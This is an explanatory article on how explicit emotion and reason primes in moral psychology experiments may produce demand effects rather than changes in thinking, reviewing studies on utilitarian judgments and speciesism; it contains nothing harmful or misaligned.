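# Demand effects and explicit primes of intuition and deliberation in moral psychology experiments

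## What these experiments test and how the primes are worded

Since about 2001, much of moral psychology has been about whether a given moral judgment comes from quick intuition or slower deliberation. Researchers can't settle this for a particular judgment just by comparing intuitive people with reflective ones. Kahane notes in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* that people with a high "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought, may differ from everyone else in many other ways that affect their moral views. Researchers therefore need to assign people to groups at random and then make one group think more intuitively than the other. If the groups' judgments then differ, the difference in thinking is the likely cause, provided that the manipulation changed how people thought and changed nothing else that matters.

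An explicit prime (many papers call it a conceptual prime) is a text that participants read before they answer, in which researchers openly tell them to rely on emotion or intuition, or on reason. It costs nothing, takes half a minute and works in any online survey, but it also gives participants a fairly good idea of what the researcher is interested in.

### The dual-process account

Most of these experiments grew out of the dual-process account of moral judgment, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues put forward in 2001. The account builds on a general distinction between two types of thinking. Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, write that Type 1 thinking tends to be intuitive, automatic and low in effort, while Type 2 thinking is more reflective, controlled and effortful. Other writers call these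 System 1 and System 2.

Greene then linked each kind of thinking to a kind of moral answer. The usual illustration is the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. You are standing on a footbridge over the track beside a big man, and you can save the five only by pushing him off, so that his body stops the trolley and he dies. Researchers call pushing the "utilitarian" answer, because it leaves the fewest people dead, and refusing the "deontological" answer, after moral theories built on duties and rights. They call dilemmas like this, with one life against several, sacrificial dilemmas.

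Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, argue that people refuse to push someone to his death because they have learned, from the past consequences of such acts, to attach a bad feeling to the act itself. People approve when they work out what each option will lead to and compare the numbers of dead. In a companion case, the switch dilemma, you can divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. Most people find that acceptable, and on this account they use the same cost-benefit reasoning, with no strong aversion to stop them.

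This implies that approval of pushing should fall when experimenters make people rely more on intuition and rise when they make people deliberate more.

Kahane's criticisms of the account show that the prediction is narrower than it looks. One can believe that there are two kinds of thinking without believing that each favours its own kind of moral judgment, so a failed prediction would count against Greene's version but not against the general idea. In the footbridge case, pushing is also both the utilitarian option and the counterintuitive one. Counterintuitive answers are not always utilitarian. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that one must not lie even to prevent a murder, a deontological verdict that most people find absurd at first. If prompting people to reason did raise approval of pushing, it might be because reasoning favours utilitarian answers, or only because it favours answers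 that go against the first impression. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to add cases where the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, such as lying to save a life.

### Intuition, emotion and low effort are different things

Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, define intuition as "fast, automatic, and low-effort thinking". The definition rightly leaves out emotion, because an answer can be intuitive without involving any feeling. In a well-known trick question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people are asked how much the ball costs. "Ten cents" comes to mind at once, though the correct answer is five cents, and hardly anyone feels any emotion about it.

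Emotion without intuition is just as common. Someone who spends a month agonising over whether to move a parent into a care home is deliberating hard while upset. Low effort is also distinct from intuition, since a participant who clicks the middle of every scale to finish the survey sooner makes very little effort and may not use intuition at all.

The link between intuition and emotion in moral judgment is disputed. Kahane grants that deontological judgments rest on intuition, but he thinks the evidence is far from conclusive that emotion drives them rather than just influences them. He also points out that these judgments respond to a more complex range of features of a case than one would expect of a crude gut reaction.

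Many primes combine instructions to be emotional, quick and unreflective. If participants' answers then change, researchers can't tell which instruction caused the change.

### Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence

Nearly all the early evidence came from sacrificial dilemmas. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that these dilemmas capture only one of two ways in which utilitarians depart from common sense. The one they capture is instrumental harm, which means harming one person as a means to a greater good for others. The other is impartial beneficence, which means promoting everyone's good equally, without favoring oneself or those close to one. A committed utilitarian accepts both, but the two are separate among ordinary people. In the samples Kahane and colleagues studied, people with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence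 and lower on instrumental harm.

Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two. Participants rate their agreement with nine short statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers usually average the ratings for each of the two separately. One of the four instrumental harm statements is that it is right to harm an innocent person if harming them is necessary to help several other innocent people. The other three concern torture to prevent a bombing, deaths as collateral damage, and a short period of political oppression for the sake of general well-being.

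One of the five impartial beneficence statements is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure, since one kidney is enough to be healthy. Another is that people should care equally about all human beings, however close or distant. The subscale's name can be slightly misleading. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* sorts the five items into three on duties to help, one on whether failing to help is as bad as harming, and one on impartiality itself. A shift in the average score could therefore come mostly from a change in how much sacrifice people think morality demands.

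Researchers testing a prime can use the scale to distinguish two hypotheses that the footbridge case cannot separate. If intuition works against utilitarian thinking in general, an intuition prime should lower both scores. If it works only against harming people, the prime should lower only the instrumental harm score. Capraro, Everett and Earp designed three experiments around this comparison in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*. This was a new use of the scale, which Kahane and colleagues made to measure lasting differences between people. When Capraro and colleagues began, it was an open question how far a few lines of instructions could shift the answers.

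### What participants read

The most common explicit primes are the emotion induction and the reason induction, in which participants read that emotion (or reason) leads to good decisions and are asked to rely on it. The standard wording comes from *Signaling Emotion and Reason in Cooperation* (Levine, Barasch and colleagues, 2018). Capraro and colleagues used it in their first study, adapting only the final request.

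Participants in the emotion group read that people sometimes decide by feeling and sometimes by logic. They then read that "many people believe that emotion leads to good decision-making" and that those who use feelings instead of logic make "emotionally satisfying decisions". They were then asked to answer the nine questions "by relying on emotion, rather than reason". The reason group read an equivalent text favoring reason, with the two opening sentences swapped and "rationally satisfying decisions" at the end. Each of the nine statements appeared on its own page above the reminder "Rely on emotion", or the equivalent for reason, so participants saw the instruction ten times, counting the introduction.

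Besides an instruction, that paragraph contains a claim about what many people believe and a promise about how participants' decisions will turn out. Both are persuasion that isn't needed to make someone think differently, and they add to the impression that the researcher prefers a particular way of answering.

Capraro and colleagues rewrote the text for their second study because they wanted to know what people think is right rather than what they find satisfying. They replaced "emotion" with "intuition", promised "better decisions", and added that when something "feels right", this is often a good sign that it is right. They asked participants in the intuition group to focus on their "first, emotional response" and their gut feeling, and to try not to think too much. The prime therefore refers to intuition, emotion and low effort together.

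The added sentence causes a separate problem because it is a claim about morality. Participants who believe the claim gain a reason to trust their revulsion at harming someone, even if they think just as long and hard as before. The reason group got a matching claim about what "makes logical sense".

For the third study, Capraro and colleagues returned to a short text and the word "emotion" but kept the phrase "better decisions". They suspected that the long passage had lost some participants' interest and that "intuition" was less evocative than "emotion". The primes in the three studies differ in length, in the kind of thinking they name and in the benefit they attribute to it. None of the studies had an unprimed group, so a difference between the two primed groups cannot show whether the emotion text lowered scores, the reason text raised them, or both.

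### Recall primes, covert primes and indirect manipulations

A recall prime is a writing task about a time when intuition, or careful reasoning, led to a good outcome. In the version that Isler and Yilmaz describe, participants write a paragraph of eight to ten sentences. The intuition group writes about an occasion when their "intuition/first instinct" took them "in the right direction". A vivid memory of intuition working well is meant to make people rely on it in the next task. The writing task includes no instruction to do so, but its topic is a broad hint. In their own recall conditions, Isler and Yilmaz also placed a reminder to rely on emotion, or on reason, on every question screen, which makes the recall prime partly an induction.

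A covert prime is meant to trigger a way of thinking without participants noticing. In a scrambled-sentence task, participants put jumbled words into order, and in the reflection group some of the words relate to thinking, such as "analyse" or "ponder". Other researchers have printed the questions in hard-to-read type or shown a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker*. Ghasemi and colleagues tested a related idea about religious belief by randomly varying whether participants answered three trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem before or after rating their belief in God. Answering the trick questions may itself put people in a more reflective frame of mind.

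An indirect manipulation changes the conditions under which participants answer without indicating which kind of thinking the researcher wants. The main examples are time limits and memory tasks. Under time pressure, participants have to answer within, say, 5 or 10 seconds, while the comparison group often has to wait at least 10 or 20 seconds before answering. In a memory task (researchers call this cognitive load), participants might memorise the positions of four dots in a three-by-three grid, answer a question while remembering the pattern, and then pick out the grid they saw. Deliberation needs time and working memory, so reducing either should make answers rely more on intuition.

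Memorizing a row of dots should not make people's moral judgments depend more on emotion, at least not directly, because the dots don't arouse stronger feelings. An emotion induction and a memory task therefore test somewhat different hypotheses, even when papers describe both as "promoting intuition".

The labels in a methods section can also mislead. In Isler and Yilmaz's time-limit conditions, participants under pressure saw "Be quick!" beside a timer, and those who had to wait saw "Carefully consider your answer". The second message is close to a reason induction. Checking the on-screen text can therefore help readers judge whether a published manipulation was indirect.

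### Demand effects, and how to read d

Demand characteristics are the cues in a study, such as its title, consent form, instructions, and question order, from which participants can work out what it is about or what the researcher expects of them. A demand effect is the change in answers caused by those cues rather than by the process under study.

Capraro and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their own primes, which they call "transparent with respect to their purpose". They write that participants may answer according to what they believe "must be the function of intuition or reason". For example, someone in the emotion group might tick "disagree" on the statement about harming an innocent person for either of two reasons. She may consult her feelings and recoil from the idea, or she may reason calmly that an emotional person would disagree. The second reason relies on a lay theory, meaning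 what ordinary people believe emotion or reason would recommend in a given case.

Researchers usually report the size of such a shift as a standardised difference, written d: the difference between two group means divided by the spread of scores. The spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single person's score from the group average. Dividing by it lets one compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that counted correct answers out of five. Suppose that the reason group averages 4.4 on instrumental harm, the emotion group averages 3.7, and the standard deviation in both is 1.4 (the numbers are invented):

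- Difference between the means: 4.4 − 3.7 = 0.7 points
- Divided by the spread: 0.7 ÷ 1.4 = 0.5, so d = 0.5

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Some papers report g instead, which is d with a slight correction for small samples and can be read the same way. Even a medium difference leaves a lot of overlap between groups. If scores are bell-shaped and d is 0.5, a randomly chosen member of the reason group would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the emotion group about 64 times in 100. At a d of 0.2, this falls to about 56, compared with 50 by chance. Because d measures the size of a difference and not its cause, a d of 0.5 could come entirely from participants who recoiled, entirely from participants who guessed what recoiling would look like, or from any mixture.

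## How an explicit prime can change answers without changing thinking

Capraro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and paid them 50 cents each. Suppose that one participant would normally choose 4, the middle of the scale, for the statement about harming an innocent person to help several others. She reads the emotion text and chooses 2. She could have got from 4 to 2 in at least four ways:

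- P (process): She consults her feelings and lets them settle the matter. Her thinking has changed.
- L (lay theory): She thinks about the statement just as she would have anyway, but gives the answer that she supposes an emotional person would give.
- H (hypothesis): She guesses that the researchers expect emotion to make people reject harm, and she would like their study to work.
- E (endorsement): She reads that many people believe emotion leads to good decisions. This persuades her to put more weight on a revulsion she felt already, or gives her permission to admit to it.

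L differs from H because she may have a firm view of what an emotional person would say and no idea what the researchers predict. She can guess their prediction fairly easily, though. The prime mentions both people who decide by feeling and people who decide by logic, so she can work out that another group is probably reading the opposite prime.

### The same total from different mixtures

Across a whole study, the difference between the two groups' averages is the sum of what each route contributes:

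Observed difference = P + L + H + E

Researchers observe only the total, although P is the only part of it that bears on whether intuition and deliberation favour different moral judgments. The four studies below are invented. Each number is the reason group's average approval of instrumental harm minus the emotion group's, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Study | P | L | H | E | Observed difference |
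|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

In study A, the whole difference comes from changed thinking, while in study B nobody's thinking changed. In study D, the prime changed thinking a good deal, but some participants guessed the hypothesis and answered against it, which hid a third of the effect. A bigger sample or a repeat with the same text wouldn't help anyone tell these studies apart, because either would only estimate the 0.6 more precisely.

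Published descriptions often assume study A. For example, *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) describes the prime as a manipulation that "induces people to think emotionally or deliberatively", which amounts to setting L, H and E to zero.

The sum is an accounting device and shouldn't be taken too literally. A participant who finds the praise of emotion convincing may try harder to consult her feelings, and then there is no single right way to divide the shift in her answers between E and P. The sum still helps readers ask which terms a particular manipulation could have changed.

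### Which manipulations move which terms

The entries below are what one would expect from the wording and the task. They are not measurements.

| Manipulation | P | L | H | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion or reason induction | intended | yes | yes | yes |
| The same text without the praise | intended | yes | yes | little |
| Recall prime | intended | some | some | yes |
| Time limit or memory task | intended | little | little | none |
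| Request to answer as an emotional person would | little | yes | little | none |
| Praise of emotion with no instruction to use it | little | some | some | yes |
| Statement of the hypothesis with no instruction about thinking | none | little | yes | none |

A recall prime scores high on endorsement because participants write their own testimonial for intuition or for careful reasoning. The entries for time limits are "little" rather than "none" because participants under time pressure may well suspect that the researchers want gut reactions.

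Researchers can roughly estimate E by running the induction with and without its praise and measuring the difference in results. They can also learn roughly how large L could be by asking a separate group to answer as an emotional person would.

Capraro and colleagues defend their primes with a comparison of this kind. They point out that time pressure and memory tasks had also lowered approval of sacrificial harm in earlier studies, and argue that their own manipulation therefore worked in a similar way. This form of argument is good, because if manipulations with little room for L or E move answers in the same direction, P is probably above zero. But agreement in direction doesn't show how much of the primed effect is P, so it can't separate study A from study C. The defence also depends on how solid the earlier findings are, and it covers only instrumental harm, since Capraro and colleagues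 say that nobody had yet tested impartial beneficence with such methods.

### Orne's active participant

The worry behind L and H is old. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) opens with a complaint from 1908 that people in experiments cheerfully report whatever the investigator is most eager to find. Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, thought psychologists had copied physics too closely, carefully describing what they did to participants but paying little attention to how participants understood it.

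Some of the evidence was informal. Orne's group asked acquaintances for a favour and then requested five push-ups, and the acquaintances usually asked "Why?" Similar people who had been asked to take part in a brief experiment usually answered the same request with "Where?"

In another trial, a researcher gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each with 224 additions to do, took away their watches and promised to return eventually. The researcher gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. Other participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they also tended to continue for hours. When asked afterwards, they said the task was an endurance test or something similar.

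These groups had only three or four people each, so the numbers are weak evidence. The participants' explanation matters more for priming studies, because it shows that they came up with a purpose for a pointless task. They would presumably also look for the purpose of a paragraph recommending emotion.

Orne concluded that taking part in an experiment is a form of problem-solving. Participants want to be a "good subject", so they try to work out what the study is for and answer in a way that supports it. Their behavior therefore depends on both the researcher's manipulation and the demand characteristics they perceive. Orne thought it futile to seek an experiment without such cues. From long interviews, Orne judged that participants are largely unaware of playing the good subject.

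A small experiment by Orne and Karl Scheibe comes closer to isolating the cues. Researchers at the time were studying sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours with very little to see or hear. Orne and Scheibe kept the trappings, including release forms and a red panic button, but left out the deprivation. Participants sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. A comparison group of ten spent four hours in the same room without the button and were told they were controls. The groups differed in the direction the trappings suggested on 13 of 14 measures, though only six of the differences were significant even by a lenient test. In the notation used here, the study produced an effect even though P was zero by design.

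Orne's participants met their researchers face to face, and many were students who cared about science. A Mechanical Turk worker earning 50 cents may care less about whether the study works, which would shrink H. But it needn't shrink L, because she can follow the instruction as she understands it without caring about the study. Klein and colleagues (2012) point out that running a study on a computer doesn't remove the cues, since participants can still go along with expectations they pick up from the screen.

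Orne also suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose of a study "effectively but not obviously". When the purpose is too plain, participants may try so hard to be honest that they end up biased the other way. There is little reason to think this protects explicit primes from demand effects, because their wording names the kind of thinking and leaves participants to infer which answer goes with it. Participants who make that inference themselves may not feel pushed.

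### Faking, imagining and really experiencing

Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article*, show that it is too simple to say a participant has either changed her thinking or just changed her answer. They want researchers to ask what she believes the hypothesis is, whether she wants to go along with it or resist it, and how she then produces the response. She may fake the response, imagine it, or use what they call phenomenological control.

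A participant who fakes chooses 2 while still thinking 4. A participant who uses imagination deliberately pictures the innocent victim, and the picture upsets her. Corneille and Lush compare this to watching a film, where viewers respond with emotion even though they know the events aren't real. In phenomenological control, a person produces an experience to fit what she expects but doesn't notice that she is producing it, so it seems to happen by itself. Corneille and Lush cite a 1966 experiment in which participants had to say whether samples of distilled water contained salt. None of the samples did, but about 30% of participants later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted it.

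So a real feeling doesn't prove that the prime worked as the researchers intended. The participant who pictures the victim feels real distress, which lowers her score, and this looks like P. But she may have pictured the victim, rather than the several people who will go without help, because she believes that emotional people care about victims. If so, her lay theory determined which emotion she felt, and that emotion determined her answer. Another participant, who thinks of emotion as anger, might have pictured the terrorist in the item about torture and approved of torture more.

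For a test of the dual-process account, it seems best to count such cases under L. The account concerns the intuitions people bring to a case, and here the participant produced a feeling because the prime called for it. Corneille and Lush would add that whether such responses are a problem depends on what researchers claim. If they claim only that this paragraph changes what people tick on this scale, even faking doesn't undermine the claim. If they claim that the paragraph makes people feel something, only faking is a problem. If they also claim to know how it does so, imagined and unknowingly produced experiences threaten the conclusion as well.

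### What people think emotion recommends

Route L works only if people share a belief about which answer emotion or reason would lead to. If half thought that emotional people approve of harm and half thought the opposite, their performances would cancel out. Levine and colleagues, who wrote the standard prime, also measured such a belief in the prisoner's dilemma.

In Levine and colleagues' version, two players each hold 30 lottery tickets and choose whether to keep them or transfer them to the other player, and the researchers double whatever a player transfers. Each player does better by keeping, but both do better if both transfer than if both keep. The researchers showed 364 people how an earlier player had supposedly described the decision, either "based on emotion" or "based on reason", and offered a chance at a $75 bonus for correctly predicting what that player did. Of those who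 read "emotion", 60.7% predicted a transfer, compared with 23.2% of those who read "reason".

A single word describing a stranger produced this gap of more than 37 percentage points. The participants also thought the emotional player felt more empathy and compassion, and cared more about other people's outcomes. Greed and fear were on the list too, but participants mostly didn't associate them with emotion.

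The belief is partly about the word "emotion" itself. Participants also rated how much the player had relied on emotion and how intuitively and quickly the player had decided. Their predictions of cooperation correlated most with the emotion ratings (0.37), less with the intuition ratings (0.23) and not at all with the speed ratings (−0.01). "Emotion" may well be the more evocative word, as Capraro and colleagues suspected, but that could be because it changes how people think or because everyone knows which answer is expected.

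In a later experiment, Levine and colleagues gave the emotion or reason induction to 692 players, who then made their own choices. Before each choice, players predicted what a partner who had used emotion or reason would do, then saw a reminder to rely on emotion or reason themselves. So players had expressed their lay theory of how emotion or reason affects choices just before the researchers asked them to use one or the other.

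| Partner's way of deciding | Players predicting that the partner cooperates | Emotion-primed players who cooperate | Reason-primed players who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 62.1% | 57.0% | 31.5% |
| Reason | 32.9% | 46.9% | 33.2% |

Players primed with emotion cooperated more, much as players thought emotional people would. Levine and colleagues conclude that emotion and reason have a causal effect on cooperation. Random assignment does show that the priming text had a causal effect, but not that the effect went through emotion, since a player acting out the stereotype would also cooperate more. Levine and colleagues had raised a similar concern about their previous study, in which players reported how they had decided. They noted that the link between those reports and cooperation might reflect lay beliefs. Replacing the self-report with an instruction doesn't remove that possibility.

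Emotion-primed players cooperated less with a partner who had used reason (46.9%) than with one who had used emotion (57.0%). This counts against the simplest form of L, because players mechanically following the rule "emotional people cooperate" would treat both partners alike. Perhaps the lay theory also includes emotional people being hurt by cold ones, or perhaps some players really were consulting their feelings.

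Lay people have a theory about sacrificial dilemmas too. In *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, Rom (2017) told 100 Americans how a student named Brad had answered three dilemmas. They rated him warmer (5.45 against 4.50 on a seven-point scale) but less competent (4.86 against 5.49) when he refused to cause harm than when he accepted it for the sake of a better outcome. Rom writes that lay people, like many researchers, equate refusing harm with strong feeling and accepting it with strong reasoning. Intuition primes are likewise supposed to make people more likely to refuse harm, and deliberation primes to make them more likely to accept it.

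Rom also found that people know how their dilemma answers look to others, and that they changed their public answers to suit the situation while their private judgments stayed the same. This makes the permission part of E more plausible, because someone who privately accepts a sacrifice but fears seeming cold has an excuse to endorse it openly once the researchers have praised reason.

### Isn't obedience the point?

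A defender of explicit primes can reply that this objection would apply to every experiment that relies on participants following instructions. The researchers asked people to rely on emotion, and people did. Nobody calls it a demand effect when participants memorise a pattern of dots because they were told to.

But memorising the dots is the change the researcher wants, and a recall test will show whether it happened. "Rely on emotion" is different because a participant can obey it in good faith either by consulting her feelings or by giving the answer she takes to be the emotional one, and she may not know which she is doing. The reply works only if obeying the instruction changes her thinking as well as her answer.

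Orne suggested a control for drug trials that makes the difference clear. Researchers ask some people to act as if they had taken the drug, without giving it to them. If these people behave like those who took it, they have followed their instructions and shown only that people know what the drug is supposed to do.

It is also unclear how far participants can direct themselves to think intuitively or deliberately, a question Capraro and colleagues raise in a footnote. Deliberating on request seems feasible, at least for someone willing to slow down. Having a stronger feeling on request about a one-sentence statement seems harder, and the harder it is, the more tempted participants are to give the expected answer without the feeling.

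The reply does succeed for one practical question. If a hospital wants to know what will happen when it tells its ethics committee to "go with your gut", it needs only the total effect, regardless of how much of that effect comes from a change in thinking.

### Why a selective pattern does not rule out L

Capraro and colleagues found that their primes changed participants' endorsement of instrumental harm but left their endorsement of impartial beneficence about the same. This does not rule out a demand effect, because participants who were playing along might not have shifted on everything.

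That does rule out crude playing along, such as marking every statement lower after reading "emotion". But a lay theory can apply to one set of statements and not to another. Most people probably have a clear idea of what an emotional person thinks about harming an innocent. It is less clear what she would think about giving a kidney to a stranger, because compassion suggests that she would favour it and attachment to her own family suggests that she wouldn't. If half the emotion group raises its beneficence scores by half a point for the first reason and the other half lowers them by half a point for the second, the average doesn't change.

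*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) gives some indirect support to this. Its four studies, with 2,086 people, examined whom people prefer as social partners. Previous work had found that people trust those who refuse instrumental harm more than those who endorse it. In these studies, people preferred a partial person to an impartially beneficent one as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader. Ordinary people clearly distinguish between these two parts of utilitarianism, but the studies did not test whether they also think that emotion bears on one and not the other.

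Research on the rubber hand illusion shows that a selective pattern of answers can mislead. A researcher strokes a visible fake hand and the participant's own hidden hand at the same time, and many people report that the fake hand feels like theirs. They agree much less with control statements, such as that their own hand is turning rubbery. Researchers had relied on that contrast to guard against demand effects. Lush described the procedure to people who had never undergone it and asked what they would expect to feel. Corneille and Lush report that these people's expectations showed the same contrast.

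Researchers could do the same with an explicit prime. They would show the emotion text, the reason text and the nine statements to people who haven't taken the survey, and ask them to predict how someone would answer after reading each text. Capraro and colleagues suggest something similar in their footnote. If the predictors expect the emotion text to lower both scores but only instrumental harm falls in the real study, the result counts against L. If they expect only instrumental harm to fall, the selective pattern gives no reason to prefer P. Even then, as Orne said of such methods, the match would make demand characteristics a plausible cause but wouldn't prove that they were the actual cause.

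## What the moral judgment studies using these primes found

In 2019, Capraro and colleagues reported that priming intuition lowered people's approval of instrumental harm but had little effect on their approval of impartial beneficence. A year later, Caviola and Capraro used nearly the same prime to study how much people favour humans over animals, and dogs over pigs, and mostly found larger differences. The results are fairly consistent across the six main experiments. It is much less clear that they are about emotion and reason, because one could predict many of them from ordinary people's beliefs about emotional and rational decision-makers.

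### Lower approval of harm, unchanged approval of beneficence

The table gives each primed group's average scores on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The values of d are calculated from the means and standard deviations that Capraro and colleagues report. A positive d means the reason group scored higher.

| Study | Participants | Instrumental harm: reason / intuition | d | Impartial beneficence: reason / intuition | d |
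|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263 | 4.27 / 3.54 | 0.49 | 4.02 / 4.14 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 246 | 4.45 / 4.00 | 0.32 | 4.36 / 4.23 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 461 | 4.28 / 3.82 | 0.30 | 4.28 / 4.29 | −0.01 |

Across the studies, weighted by size, the average difference on instrumental harm is about 0.36 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.23 to 0.48), which corresponds to half a point on the seven-point scale. On impartial beneficence it is zero, plus or minus 0.13.

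Capraro and colleagues thought the null result on beneficence was already meaningful after Study 1, because they calculated that their sample could detect a small effect. That seems too generous, since their calculation appears to apply to the comparison between the two subscales. A simple comparison of two groups of about 130 people has an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.35 and would usually miss a d of 0.2. The null result is convincing only when the three studies are considered together.

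They predicted an interaction, meaning that the prime would shift one score more than the other. In Study 1, which they hadn't preregistered, the prime shifted instrumental harm by about 0.85 points more than beneficence (p < .001). They preregistered Study 2, recording the design and analysis in advance, and the difference shrank to about 0.3 points, which was not significant at the usual .05 level (p = .076). They considered this close enough to be encouraging and ran a larger preregistered study, in which the difference was about 0.5 points (p < .001).

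The wording of the primes changed each time, so the studies are not exact replications. When Capraro and colleagues replaced Study 2's long text about "intuition" with a short one about "emotion" in Study 3, the effect on instrumental harm was almost the same (0.32 in Study 2 and 0.30 in Study 3). The interaction was clearer in Study 3 mainly because the sample had nearly doubled and the small difference in beneficence had disappeared. The larger effect in Study 1 is also weak evidence that its wording mattered, since a gap of 0.2 between studies of this size can easily arise by chance.

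Study 2's results didn't stand out, even though its text also told participants that what feels right often is right. One might expect them to stand out if participants were mostly responding to the praise of intuition (route E). The result is only slight evidence against route E, because the studies were too small to compare the wordings with any precision.

### Humans over animals, dogs over pigs

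Caviola and Capraro studied speciesism, the tendency to give some individuals priority over others because of their species. They distinguished anthropocentric speciesism, which favours humans over animals, from pet speciesism, which favours pets such as dogs over other animals. In each of three preregistered studies, they randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to read the emotion or the reason induction and then answer questions about humans or dogs.

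In Study 1, participants chose between saving a human and saving a very intelligent chimpanzee, or between a dog and a pig, on a scale whose midpoint meant flipping a coin. In Study 2, participants said how they would divide $100 between a charity for humans and one for animals, or between a charity for dogs and one for pigs. In Study 3, participants answered nine questions that set humans or dogs against chimpanzees, elephants and pigs. Higher scores mean a stronger preference for humans or dogs. The values of d are again calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

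| Study | Favouring humans: reason / emotion | d | Favouring dogs: reason / emotion | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scale of 1 to 7) | 6.42 / 5.97 | 0.32 | 5.23 / 6.15 | −0.64 |
| 2 (dollars out of 100) | 72.86 / 55.20 | 0.66 | 63.31 / 74.36 | −0.51 |
| 3 (scale of 1 to 7) | 6.17 / 5.70 | 0.35 | 4.29 / 5.16 | −0.60 |

Participants primed with emotion favoured humans less, and dogs more, than participants primed with reason did. This interaction was significant in all three studies (p < .001). Because the differences go in opposite directions, they can't come from a general habit, such as emotion-primed participants preferring the ends of the scale.

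As a manipulation check, Caviola and Capraro also asked participants what had guided their decisions and excluded those whose answer didn't match the prime. This removed 145 of 805 people in Study 1 (18%), 87 of 595 in Study 2 (15%) and 33 of 468 in Study 3 (7%). Such exclusions can create a difference between groups even when the prime has no effect.

Caviola and Capraro proposed, to explain the results, that people who think emotionally go by how much they like each being, whereas people who deliberate go by how much moral status they think it deserves. In Study 2, participants liked humans and animals about equally (4.11 on a scale where 4 means equal) but thought humans mattered more morally (5.25). They liked dogs much more than pigs (5.70) but thought dogs mattered only slightly more morally (4.48). Liking predicted donations better in the emotion group, and moral status predicted them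 better in the reason group.

In Study 3, though, the explanation accounts only for the results on dogs. Participants liked humans much more than the other animals (5.45), almost as much as they favoured them on moral status (5.61), so switching from one standard to the other should have made little difference to how they treated humans. But the emotion group still favoured humans less, by about as much as in Study 1.

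The pattern of predictors doesn't rule out route L either, because a participant who wants to answer as an emotional person would can do so in an obvious way, by favouring whichever animal she likes more.

### The Polish study

Broncel, Trojan and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emotional and Rational Thinking on Two Types of Speciesism*, tested both findings in Poland. They recruited 743 people through social media groups and told some to rely on logic and reason and others to rely on emotions and first impressions. They told the rest only how many questions there were. Everyone then divided 100 zloty between two charities, seven times. The researchers chose a dog, a bear, a fish and a rat as the animals because they thought Caviola and Capraro had used only animals that people like or feel neutral about.

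The result for pets replicated. The reason group favoured dogs less than the emotion group did when dogs were paired with bears or fish, but not with rats. The result for humans did not replicate, as the three groups gave about the same share to humans overall (p = .90). The primed groups differed only when humans were paired with fish, where the emotion group favoured humans slightly more, the opposite of the original finding.

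The answers to the manipulation check are at least as interesting:

| Instruction | Said reason guided them | Said emotion guided them | Said something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on reason | 111 (45%) | 86 (35%) | 51 (21%) |
| Rely on emotion | 86 (35%) | 136 (56%) | 22 (9%) |
| None | 106 (42%) | 118 (47%) | 28 (11%) |

Compared with no instruction, the instruction to use reason raised the share of people who said they had used reason by about 3 percentage points, and the instruction to use emotion raised the share who said they had used emotion by about 9 points. Broncel and colleagues excluded 244 people for failing the check, and the counts imply that all of them came from the two primed groups, which lost about half their members. The surviving result for pets therefore compares people who said they used reason with people who said they used emotion, and these groups might treat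 dogs differently even without any instruction.

I'd be inclined to take the null result for humans seriously all the same.

 

The remaining primed groups, of 111 and 136 people, were large enough that a difference of 0.66, which Caviola and Capraro found with a similar donation task, would almost certainly have been detected. A smaller difference, of about 0.3, could have been missed. Broncel and colleagues suspect that their sample explains why they found no difference, since 411 of the 499 remaining participants were women, and the women favoured humans less than the men did. The participants were fond of animals, and on average gave slightly more to dogs than to humans. But across the four pairings they gave humans 61 zloty out of 100, which left plenty of room for a prime to move the figure either way.

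Far fewer of Caviola and Capraro's participants failed the same kind of check. Paid workers may follow instructions more faithfully than volunteers from social media, or they may be more willing to say they did. Broncel and colleagues also asked their question at the end of the survey, so participants may have been describing how they usually decide.

Broncel and colleagues call for more objective manipulations, such as making the emotion group answer quickly and showing the reason group each dilemma for at least a minute. But they would add these time limits to the instructions, so participants would still know which kind of thinking the researchers wanted, and routes L and H would remain possible.

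### What people expect of Brad

Rom's dissertation includes a direct test of the lay theory that route L depends on. Rom, Weiss and Conway (2017) also published this test in *Judging those who judge*. They told 100 Americans either that a man named Brad was a very sensitive person who focuses on his feelings or that he was a very rational person who focuses on logic. Participants then read three sacrificial dilemmas and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely Brad was to have accepted harm and how likely he was to have rejected it.

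| Description of Brad | Likely to accept harm | Likely to reject harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 3.29 | 4.59 |
| Rational | 4.92 | 3.12 |

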